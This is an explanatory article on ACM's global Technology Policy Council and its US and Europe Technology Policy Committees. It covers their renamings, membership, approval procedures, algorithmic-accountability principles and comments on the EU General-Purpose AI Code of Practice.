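# ACM's Technology Policy Council and its US and European committees

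## ACM's three policy bodies and how they got their names

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is an international learned society for computing, founded in 1947 and headquartered in New York. It is best known for its journals, its conferences and the Turing Award. It also advises governments on technology, mostly through three bodies: the global Technology Policy Council (TPC), the US Technology Policy Committee (USTPC) and the Europe Technology Policy Committee (Europe TPC). Their names are easy to mix up because ACM renamed both regional committees around 2018 and uses the word "council" for several different things.

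### How ACM governs itself

ACM often gives its membership as about 110,000. *New role*, by ACM's secretary/treasurer, Tom Crick, gives a somewhat lower figure of 103,009, taken from the society's own numbers for fiscal year 2025. More than half of those members are outside the United States. Under the *Bylaws of the Association for Computing Machinery*, professional members (people with a degree or at least two years of full-time work in the field) can vote and hold office, but student members generally can't do either.

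The members elect a president, a vice president and a secretary/treasurer for two-year terms. The current president, Elisa Bertino, began her term on 1 July 2026, as Purdue University's *Elisa Bertino elected as ACM President* (2026) announced. The 16-seat ACM Council is the society's highest authority. According to ACM's *About Governance*, its seats go to the three officers, the immediate past president, four representatives of the special interest groups (ACM's communities for single fields, such as artificial intelligence), the chair of the publications board and seven at-large members. Five of the 16 also form an ACM-wide executive committee, which oversees and can instruct the society's other committees. The US policy committee has its own, separate executive committee.

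Volunteers fill all of these seats. A paid chief executive runs the office under the direction of the ACM-wide executive committee and sits on the Council without a vote. ACM (2026) announced the latest chief executive, Alison Derbenwick Miller, in July. The staff also includes a policy director, who coordinates the society's policy activities through the TPC, according to Knowledgespeak.

ACM can put a question about its public position to the whole membership, because the bylaws count such matters among "questions of importance", but its policy documents ordinarily come from much smaller groups.

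### What each body is for

Committees and councils are different kinds of body under ACM's bylaws. Standing committees have a continuing purpose, take instructions from the ACM Council and make recommendations to it. The ACM Council may also create Councils "with a regional or other particular focus", and there are five: China, Europe, India, Technology Policy, and Diversity, Equity and Inclusion. The TPC is therefore formally a council, while the US and European policy bodies are committees. The ACM Europe Council is separate from the European policy committee. It looks after ACM's activities in Europe, including conferences and chapters, and the policy committee draws on its members' expertise.

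The TPC's job is to oversee ACM's policy work globally and coordinate it across national, regional and international arenas. The USTPC deals with policymakers in the United States, and the Europe TPC with those in Europe. When an issue needs deeper analysis, any of the three can call on specialists in ACM's special interest groups.

ACM's *US Technology Policy Committee Operating Procedures* (2025) extend the US committee's remit to federal, state and local government, and ACM elsewhere mentions Congress, the administration and the courts. The *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report of the ACM U.S. Technology Policy Committee* (2024) excludes education and workforce issues from the committee's charter. That exclusion may well go back to an older division of labour, since in July 2013 ACM's *Public Policy* listed a separate Education Policy Committee beside the US policy body.

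The European committee writes mainly to the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union. ACM lists comments to the Commission on the Data Act, which concerns access to data; the Chips Act, which concerns semiconductor manufacturing; and energy and water standards for data centers.

The addressee of an ACM policy document is a better guide to which committee wrote it than the subject is. In October 2023, the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, was working on shared principles for AI under the name Hiroshima AI Process. Although the subject was international, the US committee wrote ACM's comments because they went to the US Departments of State and Commerce.

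The regional committees are only loosely "under" the global council. ACM charters the USTPC under the TPC's auspices, and the chairs of the bodies sit on one another's committees. But the USTPC has authority to take policy positions itself, and its 2024 report attributes those positions to the committee and "not necessarily" to ACM. A USTPC document is therefore not automatically a TPC document. The report's title page could mislead a hurried reader because it lists the US committee, which is the author, followed by the Technology Policy Council.

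### From USACM to the USTPC

The US committee is by far the oldest of the three. Barbara Simons, a computer scientist then at IBM and later ACM's president, founded it in 1993. ACM said in September 2019 that it had been active in policy for more than 25 years, which fits that date.

For most of its history the committee was known as USACM, but its full name changed. It was the "U.S. Public Policy Committee" when Paula Hawthorn and Simons led its study of state voter-registration databases, published in February 2006. By July 2013 ACM was calling it the "U.S. Public Policy Council". Today's name uses "committee" again.

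The next change of name came between the April letter described below and 2 July 2018. On 1 March, USACM (2018) published a statement on personal privacy under the letterhead "ACM US Public Policy Council". *US Policy Arm of World's Largest Association of Computing Professionals Releases Letter* (USACM, 2018) used the same name in April, when it publicised a letter to Congress ahead of Mark Zuckerberg's testimony about Facebook's data breaches. On 2 July, ACM (2018) issued recommendations on the same affair from the "US Technology Policy Committee (USACM)".

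The July release uses the new full name with the old abbreviation because ACM changed the name first. The new abbreviation, "USTPC", was in use by September 2019. The committee was almost certainly the same body throughout. In both April and July, ACM described it as the focal point for the society's dealings with the US government, a phrase it also used in 2013 and in the 2025 procedures.

The European committee's renaming is harder to date. An ACM web page with material from about 2017 uses the name "ACM Europe Policy Committee" for the body, which was known as EUACM for short. By September 2019 ACM was calling it the European Technology Policy Committee, or EUTPC. The most likely date is 2018, when the American committee was also renamed, but this is inferred from the shared pattern of the two new names.

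### The global council: named in 2018, launched in 2019

The new names made more sense as parts of a larger scheme, which included a new policy council. In July 2018, ACM SIGAI's blog post *ACM Code of Ethics and USACM's New Name* told members of the special interest group on artificial intelligence about the US committee's new name. It also reported that the committee would have a new chair "under the new ACM Technology Policy Council". ACM did not announce that council to the public until 20 September 2019, some fourteen months later, in a release that can be read in Clarkson University's *Clarkson Professor Jeanna Matthews Named to Newly Formed Global Technology Policy Council* (2019).

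ACM's announcement does not explain the delay, but its records of who held which post suggest a partial explanation. ACM dates the first TPC chair's term from 2019. The chair of the European committee had held that post since 2018, but ACM also dates his seat on the TPC from 2019. The simplest reading is that ACM settled the structure and named the TPC in 2018, renamed the committees to fit, and then took until 2019 to appoint people and start work. The release's statement that the two regional committees "will now work under the auspices" of the council supports this reading. The records give only years, so they don't rule out some informal activity before the launch.

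ACM said it wanted a global body because the problems were global. Cherri Pancake, ACM's president at the time, pointed out that the leading technology companies have facilities and customers all over the world, and concluded that problems such as algorithmic bias (systematic unfairness in the results of automated systems), data leaks and the loss of online privacy do not stop at national borders. A company may build a biased hiring or lending system in one country and sell it in twenty, and a committee that addresses only the US government reaches just one of the governments concerned.

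Before ACM had a Technology Policy Council (TPC), a shared position depended on both regional committees choosing to adopt the same text. They did this in 2017, when they separately approved the same seven principles on algorithmic bias, the American committee first and the European one on 25 May. The TPC was to set a common agenda and serve as the central meeting point for ACM's dealings with governments, the computing community and the public. ACM also gave the council its own series of short technical bulletins.

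At the start, all ten of the council's members worked in the United States or Europe. They included the chairs of the American and European committees.

### Working out which body issued a document

ACM's US policy body is the US Technology Policy Committee. It is sometimes called the "US Technology Policy Council", but no ACM body has that name. ACM itself has used it in the title of a press image on the news-release service EurekAlert, *Association for Computing Machinery's US Technology Policy Council*. The mistake is understandable because the mistaken name combines "Technology" from the committee's present name with "Council" from its previous one, and sounds like a US branch of the global body. *About Governance*, on ACM's website, still uses an older name, "U.S. Public Policy Council".

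The table matches the names a reader is likely to meet with the bodies behind them.

| Name on the document | Period | Issuing body |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Public Policy Committee (USACM) | In use in 2006 | US committee |
| US Public Policy Council (USACM) | By July 2013, until spring 2018 | US committee |
| US Technology Policy Committee (USACM) | From mid-2018, for a transitional period | US committee |
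| US Technology Policy Committee (USTPC) | By September 2019, to the present | US committee |
| US Technology Policy Council | Never correct | US committee, misnamed |
| Europe Policy Committee (EUACM) | Until about 2018 | European committee |
| Europe Technology Policy Committee (EUTPC, ETPC or Europe TPC) | By September 2019, to the present | European committee |
| Technology Policy Council (TPC) | From 2019 | Global council |

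If the name on a document includes "US", the document comes from the US committee, whether the name ends in "Committee" or "Council". "Technology Policy Council" with no country or region means the global body, which cannot have produced a document dated before mid-2018. If the name is ambiguous, the date and the addressee usually identify the body.

The document itself is a safer source for the committee's name than a web page that lists it, because ACM applies its current names to older work. ACM credited the white paper *Advancing Cybersecurity Research and Education in Europe* to the Europe Policy Committee on a page from about 2017, but the European committee's present page lists the Europe Technology Policy Committee as the author. ACM has also relabelled the 2017 principles on algorithms. Its records of individual volunteers have the same problem, and one lists a member as joining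 the "ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee" in 2016, before the committee had that name. Somebody looking for the original of a 2017 document should therefore search under the old name, and should not conclude from a modern listing that the TPC already existed.

### Committees for other regions

ACM has councils in Europe, India and China, and *About Governance* credits all three with encouraging informed policy decisions. But only the United States and Europe have had their own policy committees. In its report for the year to June 2024, the USTPC said it looked forward to helping the TPC encourage "additional TPCs in other parts of the world".

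ACM next created a single committee for regions outside the United States and Europe, the Expanding Regions Technology Policy Committee (ER-TPC). In October 2025, ACM invited members anywhere in the world to join the new committee in *Shape the Future of Tech Policy* (2025), and advertised an online event the following month with accounts from members active in policy in India and Latin America. The ER-TPC is ACM's fourth policy body, although ACM's overview of its policy entities names only the older three.

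According to ACM's *Expanding Regions Technology Policy Committee*, the new committee responds to policy developments and deals with governments wherever no regional committee exists. It also helps new regional committees form, which is meant to make it gradually less necessary. It looks for regions with enough policy activity and expert members to support a committee, develops the measures ACM would use to justify creating one, and guides and supports emerging groups until they can operate independently. ACM had not published those measures when it introduced the committee, but promised more information later.

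The hope of 2024 has been only partly fulfilled. ACM now has a way to form new regional committees, but it has not announced one for India, Latin America or any other region. India does have a voice at the global level, as ACM lists the president of its India Council as an at-large member of the TPC for 2025–2026.

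## Who sits on the committees and how members join

ACM's members elect the society's president, who appoints the chair and vice chair of the US policy committee. Those two choose most of the other people with a formal role. Members do not directly elect anyone to the committee. They can join a subcommittee without a formal role, but they do not get a vote. The European committee also has a small voting group and a much larger non-voting membership.

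### The US committee's leaders

Under ACM's operating procedures for the USTPC, dated 9 January 2025, the ACM President appoints a chair and a vice chair in odd-numbered years after consulting the chair of the TPC. The chair and vice chair select two members-at-large, who advise the leadership and must also work on at least one subcommittee. These four and the immediate past chair make up the five-member Executive Committee.

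Terms last two years and can be renewed once, by the same method as the original appointment. The two at-large terms end in different years. To set this up, the chair had to choose which of the first two at-large members would serve until 30 June 2025 and which until 30 June 2026. If an at-large member leaves early, the chair alone names a replacement for the rest of the term.

ACM presidents take office in even-numbered years, so a new president normally starts with a US chair whom the previous president appointed. Elisa Bertino, president since July 2026, will not make a regular appointment to the USTPC until 2027. Her predecessor, Yannis Ioannidis, probably appointed whoever chairs the committee in December 2026.

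The Executive Committee sets priorities, creates and closes subcommittees, and looks for experts to join them. It can also change the procedures by majority vote, so the January 2025 rules may no longer be current.

Six others sit on the Executive Committee ex officio, that is, because of another post they hold. They are the chairs of the TPC and the Europe TPC, and ACM's President (or a designee), chief executive, chief operating officer and policy director. These six, three of whom are ACM staff, outnumber the five regular members. ACM did not specify in the procedures whether the six can vote, but it did specify that all members of the Executive Committee sit on the subcommittees ex officio without a vote.

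### A much larger leadership in 2024

In the year to June 2024, the ACM US Technology Policy Committee had an executive group of seven and a larger Secretariat, made up of the chair, ten subcommittee chairs and co-chairs, one member-at-large and all seven past chairs on the committee's list. The past chairs, including the committee's founder, Barbara Simons, were "permanent members". Together the two groups had twenty people, some of whom belonged to both.

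Under the 2025 procedures, the most recent past chair is the only past chair who keeps a seat on the Executive Committee. Subcommittee chairs still belong to the USTPC and report to the Executive Committee, but they do not automatically sit on it. A group of five can probably act faster than a group of twenty, which helps when a government has set a deadline for comments. But the smaller group is also less likely to include a specialist in the subject, so it may have to rely more on the subcommittee that wrote the draft.

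The leaders do not have to be career computer scientists. Ioannidis linked the last known appointments to two pressing policy topics, AI and cybersecurity, in ACM's *Preeminent US Technology Policy Organization Announces New Leadership* (2023). The new chair, Larry Medsker, was a research professor of physics who had written widely on neural networks. The vice chair, Jody Westby, ran a cybersecurity consultancy and had been director of domestic policy at the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby.

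### The eight subcommittees

Most of the USTPC's work happens in its subcommittees, whose chairs the USTPC chair appoints. There were eight in the year to June 2024.

| Subcommittee | Subject | Chair or co-chairs, year to June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Usable and accessible technology | John Murray |
| AI and Algorithmic Accountability | Policy implications of AI and new research | Jeanna Matthews |
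| Digital Governance | Government services online, development of the internet | Simson Garfinkel |
| Intellectual Property | Patents and copyright | Paul Hyland |
| Law | Legal developments that affect computing | Andrew Grosso |
| Privacy | Privacy and technology | Brian Dean |
| Security | Security of computing and related infrastructure | Carl Landwehr, Alec Yasinsac |
| Voting | Security, accuracy and accessibility of elections | Andrew Appel, Douglas Jones |

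ACM's undated web page *Subcommittees and Chairs* lists the same names, except that it has Jonathan Smith instead of Matthews for the AI subcommittee. ACM elsewhere lists Matthews as a co-chair of that subcommittee until 2025, so this page is probably more recent. The number of subcommittees may have changed since, because the Executive Committee can create or close them whenever it sees a need.

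### How an ACM member joins a US subcommittee

Any ACM member in good standing can ask to join one or more subcommittees as a general member. The procedures set no conditions on nationality, residence or seniority, so they appear to admit students and people who live outside the United States. The USTPC chair decides after consulting the chairs of the subcommittees concerned. Their agreement isn't formally required, though it would be odd for the USTPC chair to add someone over their objection.

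After joining, members take part mostly by email. The committee has a mailing list for all members, and each subcommittee and working group has its own. The lists carry news of policy activities and chances to contribute. In 2023–24 the full committee also met online about once a quarter, with guest speakers and time for new general members to introduce themselves.

ACM expects each general member of the USTPC to contribute to at least one subcommittee. The subcommittees produce the committee's statements, letters and responses to government consultations, so general members can do a substantial part of the writing. But they have no vote, and the Executive Committee and ACM management give final approval.

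The USTPC had more than 130 members in August 2021 and more than 170 in September 2023, according to ACM, and around 200 by the end of June 2024. That is only about one in 500 ACM members. Nearly all USTPC members are general members, so someone whose biography says "member of the USTPC" usually does not decide the committee's positions.

### The European committee

The European committee had 14 voting members, 8 ex officio members and 166 general members in the year to June 2024, according to Hankin (2024), *ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee Activity Report July 2023-June 2024*.

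The committee had 14 members that year: the chair, Chris Hankin; the vice chair, Paola Inverardi; the past chair, Oliver Grau; the heads of four subcommittees (AI, autonomous systems, climate change and data science); and seven other members. Hankin, Inverardi, Grau and two of the seven other members, Fabrizio Gagliardi and Manuel Hermenegildo, formed an executive, which did its business by email. The committee met in person once, in October 2023.

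The general members were new that year, when ACM first invited all its European members to apply to the committee and its subcommittees. Hankin described the response as "rapid and significant". As in the United States, general members cannot vote. They can propose and contribute to policy statements, help answer consultations, and attend an online meeting of all members at least once a year. The first such meeting, on 7 February 2024, included a panel on immersive technologies.

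The committee's membership was uneven across Europe. Members came from the United Kingdom, Germany, Italy, Spain and Switzerland, with one ex officio member each from France and Greece. Scandinavia and Central Europe had only general members, whom Hankin encouraged to join subcommittees. The United Kingdom and Switzerland are outside the European Union, although the committee writes mostly to the European Commission.

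Committee members can go on to higher office in ACM. Crick joined the ACM Europe Council, a separate body, in 2017, served on the Europe TPC from 2020 to 2024, and became ACM's secretary/treasurer in 2026.

### The global council

The names of the TPC's ten founding members appeared in iTWire's *ACM forms global technology policy council* (2019):

- Lorraine Kisselburgh, Purdue University (chair)
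- Michel Beaudouin-Lafon, Université Paris-Sud (vice chair)
- Vinton Cerf, Google
- Lorrie Cranor, Carnegie Mellon University
- Oliver Grau, Intel (chair of the European committee)
- James Hendler, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (chair of the US committee)
- Jeanna Matthews, Clarkson University
- Máire O'Neill, Queen's University Belfast
- Latanya Sweeney, Harvard University
- Michael Zimmer, Marquette University (chair of the TechBriefs committee)

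Eight of the ten worked at universities and two at technology companies. Grau, Hendler and Zimmer each chaired another ACM policy committee. A later list, which ACM published while Gabriele Kotsis was president (2020–2022), included the chair and vice chair, the two regional chairs, the TechBriefs chair, representatives of the special interest groups and members-at-large. A member can therefore join the TPC through a regional committee or a special interest group.

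ACM lists Matthews as chair of its special interest group on operating systems from 2011 to 2015, then as a member-at-large and AI subcommittee chair on the US committee. Matthews began representing the special interest groups on the Technology Policy Council in 2020 and became its vice chair in 2024 and co-chair in 2025.

Kisselburgh chaired the council until 2021. Newswise reported that Hendler, who had led the US committee since 2018, came next. Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist at Umeå University in Sweden, took over in 2024, and ACM lists Dignum and Matthews as co-chairs for 2025–2026. The co-chair arrangement may have begun slightly earlier, because the US committee's report for the year to June 2024 already mentions "the new Co-Chairs".

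Of the council's two leaders, Dignum worked in Europe and Matthews in the United States. Its membership also extended beyond those regions. In its summer newsletter, ACM (2025) named Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore as a TPC member.

Several people have moved between the three bodies. Hendler went from chair of the US committee to chair of the TPC, and Beaudouin-Lafon from vice chair of the TPC to chair of the European committee. These moves, and the chairs' seats on one another's committees, make coordination easier. They also make agreement between two of the bodies weaker evidence of a broad consensus than agreement between two unconnected organisations would be.

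### The Policy Director

A professional policy director supports the volunteers. In *Premiere Computing Society Names Seasoned Technology Policy Strategist as Policy Director* (2025), ACM announced on 15 January that Tom Romanoff would take the role, coordinating and supporting the society's policy work worldwide. Romanoff had directed the technology project at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, where he worked on subjects including AI, data privacy and cybersecurity. One of his stated aims was to add members to ACM's policy teams.

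The post includes an ex officio seat on the US Executive Committee, and Romanoff's predecessor, Adam Eisgrau, had one on the European committee too. The director can be influential without chairing anything because the same person supports all the policy bodies and stays when a chair's term ends. The European committee has also had a part-time consultant, Francisco Medeiros, who promoted its documents and kept in touch with EU policymakers.

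### Who holds the posts in December 2026

ACM gained a new president, Bertino, and a new chief executive, Alison Derbenwick Miller, in the summer of 2026. Neither change automatically replaced a policy chair, but both posts come with ex officio seats on the US Executive Committee, now held by Bertino (or a designee) and Derbenwick Miller. Derbenwick Miller was an ACM volunteer who had co-chaired its Education Board after a career of more than 30 years at the software company Oracle.

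| Post | Latest known holder | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ACM President | Elisa Bertino | In office since 1 July 2026 |
| ACM chief executive | Alison Derbenwick Miller | In office since 3 August 2026 |
| Policy Director | Tom Romanoff | Probably still in post; named January 2025 |
| Chair of the TPC | Virginia Dignum and Jeanna Matthews | Unconfirmed; their listed term was 2025–2026 |
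| Chair of the USTPC | Larry Medsker | Probably replaced; his listed term ended in 2025 |
| Chair of the Europe TPC | Michel Beaudouin-Lafon | Probably still in post; listed before July 2026 |

The US chair is the least certain. ACM lists Medsker as chair and Westby as vice chair from 2023 to 2025, and the procedures called for an appointment in 2025. If ACM had renewed Medsker's term, his entry would normally run to 2027, so someone else has most likely taken over.

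It is less clear whether the TPC's co-chairs are still in office. Terms in ACM's policy bodies tend to end on 30 June, which suggests that the co-chairs' listed term ended in mid-2026, but it may have been renewed. Clarkson University's biography of Matthews describes her as a chair of the council, but it is undated, so it doesn't show whether she still holds the post.

ACM's latest available roster for the European committee lists Beaudouin-Lafon as chair and Hankin as past chair. It also lists Ioannidis as ACM president, so it predates July 2026.

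Readers can quickly date any ACM roster by the president it names. Cherri Pancake was president until 2020, Kotsis until 2022 and Ioannidis until mid-2026. One ACM page about the US committee lists Hendler as chair and Pancake as president, so the list is at least six years old. Newer documents can also contain outdated entries. Hankin's report for 2023–24 names the right president but lists Jeremy Epstein as the US chair, although Medsker had replaced Epstein by September 2023.

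## How a statement or comment is written and approved

Under the current rules, which ACM set out in January 2025, a US policy document starts in a subcommittee and goes to the whole US Technology Policy Committee (USTPC) for comment. The committee's Executive Committee and ACM's management must then both approve it. In the year to June 2024, a larger group of volunteers determined the committee's positions, and its annual report did not mention management approval.

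### From request to publication

The US committee writes most of its documents as comments in response to a government's request for public input. It also issues statements on its own initiative. In an October 2023 statement, which ACM presented as technical expertise for a "moral panic", the committee warned that nobody could reliably detect text and images made by generative AI. It encouraged institutions not to deploy systems that claim to find and discard such material automatically.

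ACM's procedures do not explain how an idea becomes a project. A member with a proposal would presumably start with the chair of the relevant subcommittee.

The subcommittee writes the draft, and the USTPC then reviews it. ACM counts general members as part of the USTPC, so on a literal reading around 200 people can comment on every draft, including drafts from subcommittees they haven't joined.

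ACM does not define the "management" that shares the final decision. The most likely candidates are the chief executive, chief operating officer and policy director, who sit on the Executive Committee ex officio.

The two-page procedures set no voting threshold or quorum for approving a document, no deadline for members' comments and no rule on conflicts of interest. They also don't cover what happens if the Executive Committee wants to publish and management doesn't, or whether members who disagree can attach a dissent. The only majority vote in the text is for changing the procedures themselves. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a USTPC document had unanimous support or barely passed.

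### Fewer people now decide

The US committee has used at least three approval procedures since 2017. ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017) describes the earliest, used when the committee was still called USACM.

| Period | Who drafted | Who gave final approval |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Committees within USACM | The full USACM Council |
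| Year to June 2024 | Mainly subcommittees | The executive group and the Secretariat, twenty people in all |
| Since January 2025 | Subcommittees | The Executive Committee and ACM management |

ACM gave no reasons for the latest change in the procedures, so its benefits and drawbacks can only be inferred. The change probably makes the process faster. It may also improve consistency, because staff who work with all the policy bodies can notice when two of them are about to contradict each other.

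However, the committee issued five documents on AI between 6 October and 5 December 2023 under the older arrangement, so the case for speed is weaker than it looks.

The more serious drawback is a loss of independence. Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, described the US committee as "free from the influence of product vendors or other vested interests". But ACM's managers must look after the whole society, including its relations with sponsors. Google, for instance, funds the $1 million Turing Award, and the committee writes about the regulation of companies like Google. There is no evidence that management has blocked or softened a document for such a reason, but the 2025 procedures would allow it to do so without telling anyone.

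The change also costs some breadth. Subcommittee chairs and most past chairs can still comment, but they no longer share in the decision.

### The European procedure

Much less is public about how the European committee approves its documents. It streamlined its procedures in the year to June 2024 and turned its working groups into subcommittees, according to Hankin.

Hankin does not specify who gives final approval. It could be the committee's five-person executive, all 14 voting members, or either of these together with ACM staff. ACM describes the committee's statements as reflecting the expertise of "ACM Europe Council professional members", but this describes the source of the expertise and doesn't mean that the Europe Council, a separate body, approved the text.

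### Whose view a document states

A USTPC document states the committee's own view. ACM's standard disclaimer in 2017 was that the US committee's statements "do not necessarily represent the views of the Association". The committee's 2024 report has a similar disclaimer, but the wording is "not necessarily that of either ACM". Somebody may have deleted a second name, perhaps the Technology Policy Council (TPC).

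ACM has not always clearly distinguished its committees' positions from those of the whole society. In April 2018, USACM's announcement of its letter to Congress about Facebook ended with the usual disclaimer, but one of its key points urged action with the words "ACM strongly calls for Congress". A journalist could easily have reported this as the position of the whole society.

Management approval makes it harder to interpret the disclaimer that a text may not be ACM's view. Managers may be checking only for legal problems, errors or damage to the society's reputation, but ACM has not explained whether their approval also endorses the argument. The USTPC procedures do not require approval from the ACM Council, the society's highest authority. It is safest to read a USTPC document as the committee's position, published with ACM's permission, and not as evidence of what ACM's roughly 110,000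 members think.

The two European comments on AI discussed below carry no such disclaimer. They begin with a description of ACM and the Turing Award, then make each recommendation in the name of "Europe TPC". They also describe ACM and the committee as "non-lobbying", a term Medsker (2023) also used, writing as the US chair. Both committees still take sides, since they ask governments to change particular rules.

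### One set of principles, three versions

ACM's principles on algorithms show how a position can move from one committee to all three bodies. USACM's Algorithmic Accountability Working Group started the work, which led to the ACM US Public Policy Council's *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017), dated 12 January. The statement concerns algorithms that make or inform decisions about people, for example on credit, jobs or healthcare. It has seven principles:

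- **Awareness:** people who own, build or use these systems should know how they can be biased and what harm this can do.
- **Access and redress:** regulators should encourage ways for people to challenge decisions that harm them.
- **Accountability:** institutions are responsible for the decisions of their algorithms, even if they can't explain in detail how the algorithms reached them.
- **Explanation:** institutions are encouraged to explain both the general procedure and specific decisions.
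- **Data provenance:** builders should describe how they collected the training data and explore what biases it may contain.
- **Auditability:** institutions should keep records of models, data and decisions, so that auditors can investigate suspected harm.
- **Validation and testing:** institutions should test routinely for discriminatory harm, and are encouraged to publish the results.

The committee was firmer about responsibility than about openness. Under its principles, a bank would be responsible for a biased lending model even if the model were too complex to explain. But the committee only encouraged the bank to explain its decisions, and it accepted privacy and trade secrets as reasons to restrict access to data.

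That May, the European committee approved the principles, already a finished American text, and ACM reissued them unchanged as a joint statement. ACM SIGAI's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) quotes a message to USACM members from Renee Dopplick, then ACM's policy director, who wrote that the joint release would strengthen the committee's ability to expand its "policy and media impacts".

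The US and European committees wrote the next version, the *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems*, together from the start. ACM (2022) announced on 1 November that the TPC had released it. Four of its nine principles were not separate principles in 2017: legitimacy and competency, minimizing harm, security and privacy, and maintainability. Privacy, for example, had appeared in the earlier list only as a reason for limiting access to data.

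The principles for generative AI followed on 27 June 2023. They apply to systems that create new content such as text and speech, whereas the earlier versions were mainly about automated decisions. Medsker listed them as a joint product of the TPC and both regional committees, but in ACM's release about AI detection that October, Medsker credited them to "USTPC members". The joint attribution is better to cite, and ACM SIGAI's *GenAI* (2023) also links all three bodies to ACM's work on the subject.

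The committees reuse these texts. When the US standards agency NIST asked for advice on managing AI risks, the ACM US Technology Policy Committee attached the 2017 principles to its comment and noted that both committees had endorsed them. An ACM position may therefore appear in several documents without several groups having reconsidered it.

### How much the committees produce

The ACM US Technology Policy Committee listed 11 policy products for the year to June 2024. Seven concerned AI:

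| Date | Recipient | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July 2023 | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | National AI priorities |
| 7 August 2023 | Food and Drug Administration | AI in the development of drugs and biological products |
| 6 October 2023 | None (public statement) | Detection of AI-generated content |
| 15 October 2023 | Federal Election Commission | AI in political campaigns |
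| 24 October 2023 | Departments of State and Commerce | The G7's draft AI principles |
| 29 November 2023 | Copyright Office | AI and copyright |
| 5 December 2023 | Office of Management and Budget | Government agencies' use of AI |

Of the other four, two were about accessibility, one about privacy and one about secure software. Nine of the 11 went to federal bodies, so the committee's agenda depended heavily on what the government was asking about.

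The European committee listed only two written comments for the same year, both on AI. One was for a joint EU–US trade and technology body and covered AI terminology. The other, sent on 20 October 2023, answered a European Commission survey on the G7 principles. The US committee sent its own comments on the principles to Washington four days later.

In 2025, the European committee commented on the EU's code of practice for AI models and sent the Commission two environmental briefs. One argued that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, fails to require disclosure of the energy used to run models, their indirect emissions or their water consumption. The other made five recommendations on data centers, including enforceable standards for energy and water.

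All three policy items in ACM's summer 2025 newsletter were European, but the newsletter is only a selection, so the US committee may still have been active. The place to look for US documents from 2025 and 2026 is the committee's own listings, where ACM keeps the current year and the four before it. ACM's *US Technology Policy Committee Document Archive* holds older documents, back to 2000, with a warning that they may not represent current knowledge.

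### A comment in detail: the EU's code of practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the AI Act. It covers models that can do many tasks, and its strictest parts apply to models with "systemic risk", which could cause harm on a large scale. The Commission asked for evidence on the first draft on 13 November 2024. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee replied two weeks later with twelve recommendations in its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024).

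The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee answered again on 15 January 2025, after the second draft. In its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2025), it counted eight of the twelve as integrated into the new text.

| | Recommendation | Integrated, by the committee's count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cover only companies that provide models, or give companies that deploy them a proper role in the drafting | No |
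| 2 | Make clear which safeguards apply to models with lower risk | No |
| 3 | Cover models for other kinds of data, such as tables and time series | Yes |
| 4 | Cover models that classify or predict, as well as those that generate content | Yes |
| 5 | Standardise the information that providers must supply, with templates | Yes |
| 6 | Stop treating automated AI research as a systemic risk | No |
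| 7 | Involve subject experts in evaluations, and make these measurable and reproducible | Yes |
| 8 | Judge scientific rigour by a set of regularly checked criteria | Yes |
| 9 | Align with the British and American AI safety institutes | Yes |
| 10 | Draw on existing cybersecurity frameworks and develop EU standards | Yes |
| 11 | Write "release" instead of "deployment" when a provider makes a model available | No |
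| 12 | Match corrective measures to the damage that a serious incident causes | Yes |

Some of these are the technical corrections one would expect from a computing society. For example, the draft used "deployment" for a provider's release of a model, whereas the committee reserved the word for the later step in which another company integrates the model into a working system. The AI Act differs from the committee's description, defining a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its authority.

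Recommendation 6 is much more contentious. The drafters had listed the use of AI to automate AI research as a risk because it could greatly accelerate the field. The committee replied that faster development should not be seen as harmful to European science. That does not really answer the concern that safeguards might not keep up. Many ACM members would probably disagree with the committee, which did not say in its comment how its own members divided on the question.

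The count of eight is also generous. The committee counted recommendation 7 as integrated, but called the draft's reference to experts "indirect" and asked for explicit wording. It repeated recommendation 8 almost word for word and identified no change the drafters had made in response. In January it also added requests for a register of incidents, with records kept for perhaps five years, and a plan for handling security breaches.

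### Evidence of influence

The final code came out on 10 July 2025. Two weeks later, ACM's *Impact of ETPC Recommendations on the EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) announced that "several" of the committee's recommendations were in it. The announcement lists the areas the recommendations covered but does not match them to passages in the code.

At least one of the committee's requests resembles part of the final code. The committee had asked for standard information and templates, and the code includes a model documentation form, according to CEPIS's *European Commission Receives Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But the January count may not apply to the final version, because the drafters kept revising. The law firm Paul, Weiss found that they gave less detail on how companies should assess systemic risk and relied more on general principles.

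Even a close match would not prove that ACM caused the change. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Another contributor, the non-profit Partnership on AI, also reported that the final code reflected most of its recommendations. Several organisations probably asked for the same things, and the drafters may have planned some of them anyway. ACM most likely contributed to the code, but its influence cannot be measured from the evidence it has published.

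Hankin reported that the European committee persuaded the Science Advice Mechanism, which provides scientific advice to the European Commission, to add AI "explainability" to a major policy document that had not covered the subject. This would be better evidence of influence, since it involves a single request and a definite change. But Hankin did not name the document, so readers can't compare the versions.

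According to ACM, a cybersecurity report by the European Commission's top scientific advisers cited both the European committee's white paper and the US committee's principles on algorithms. The citations show that the advisers used the work, but not that it changed their advice.

The "outcomes of note" section of the US committee's 2024 report lists social media posts, press releases, interviews and webinars, but no example of an agency changing a rule.

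## How a TechBrief is produced and what the series covers

A TechBrief is a short bulletin about one technology and the policy problems it raises. A TechBriefs Committee within the TPC produces the series, and the TPC publishes it. The regional committees mostly write to a particular government, but ACM intends TechBriefs for readers in any country.

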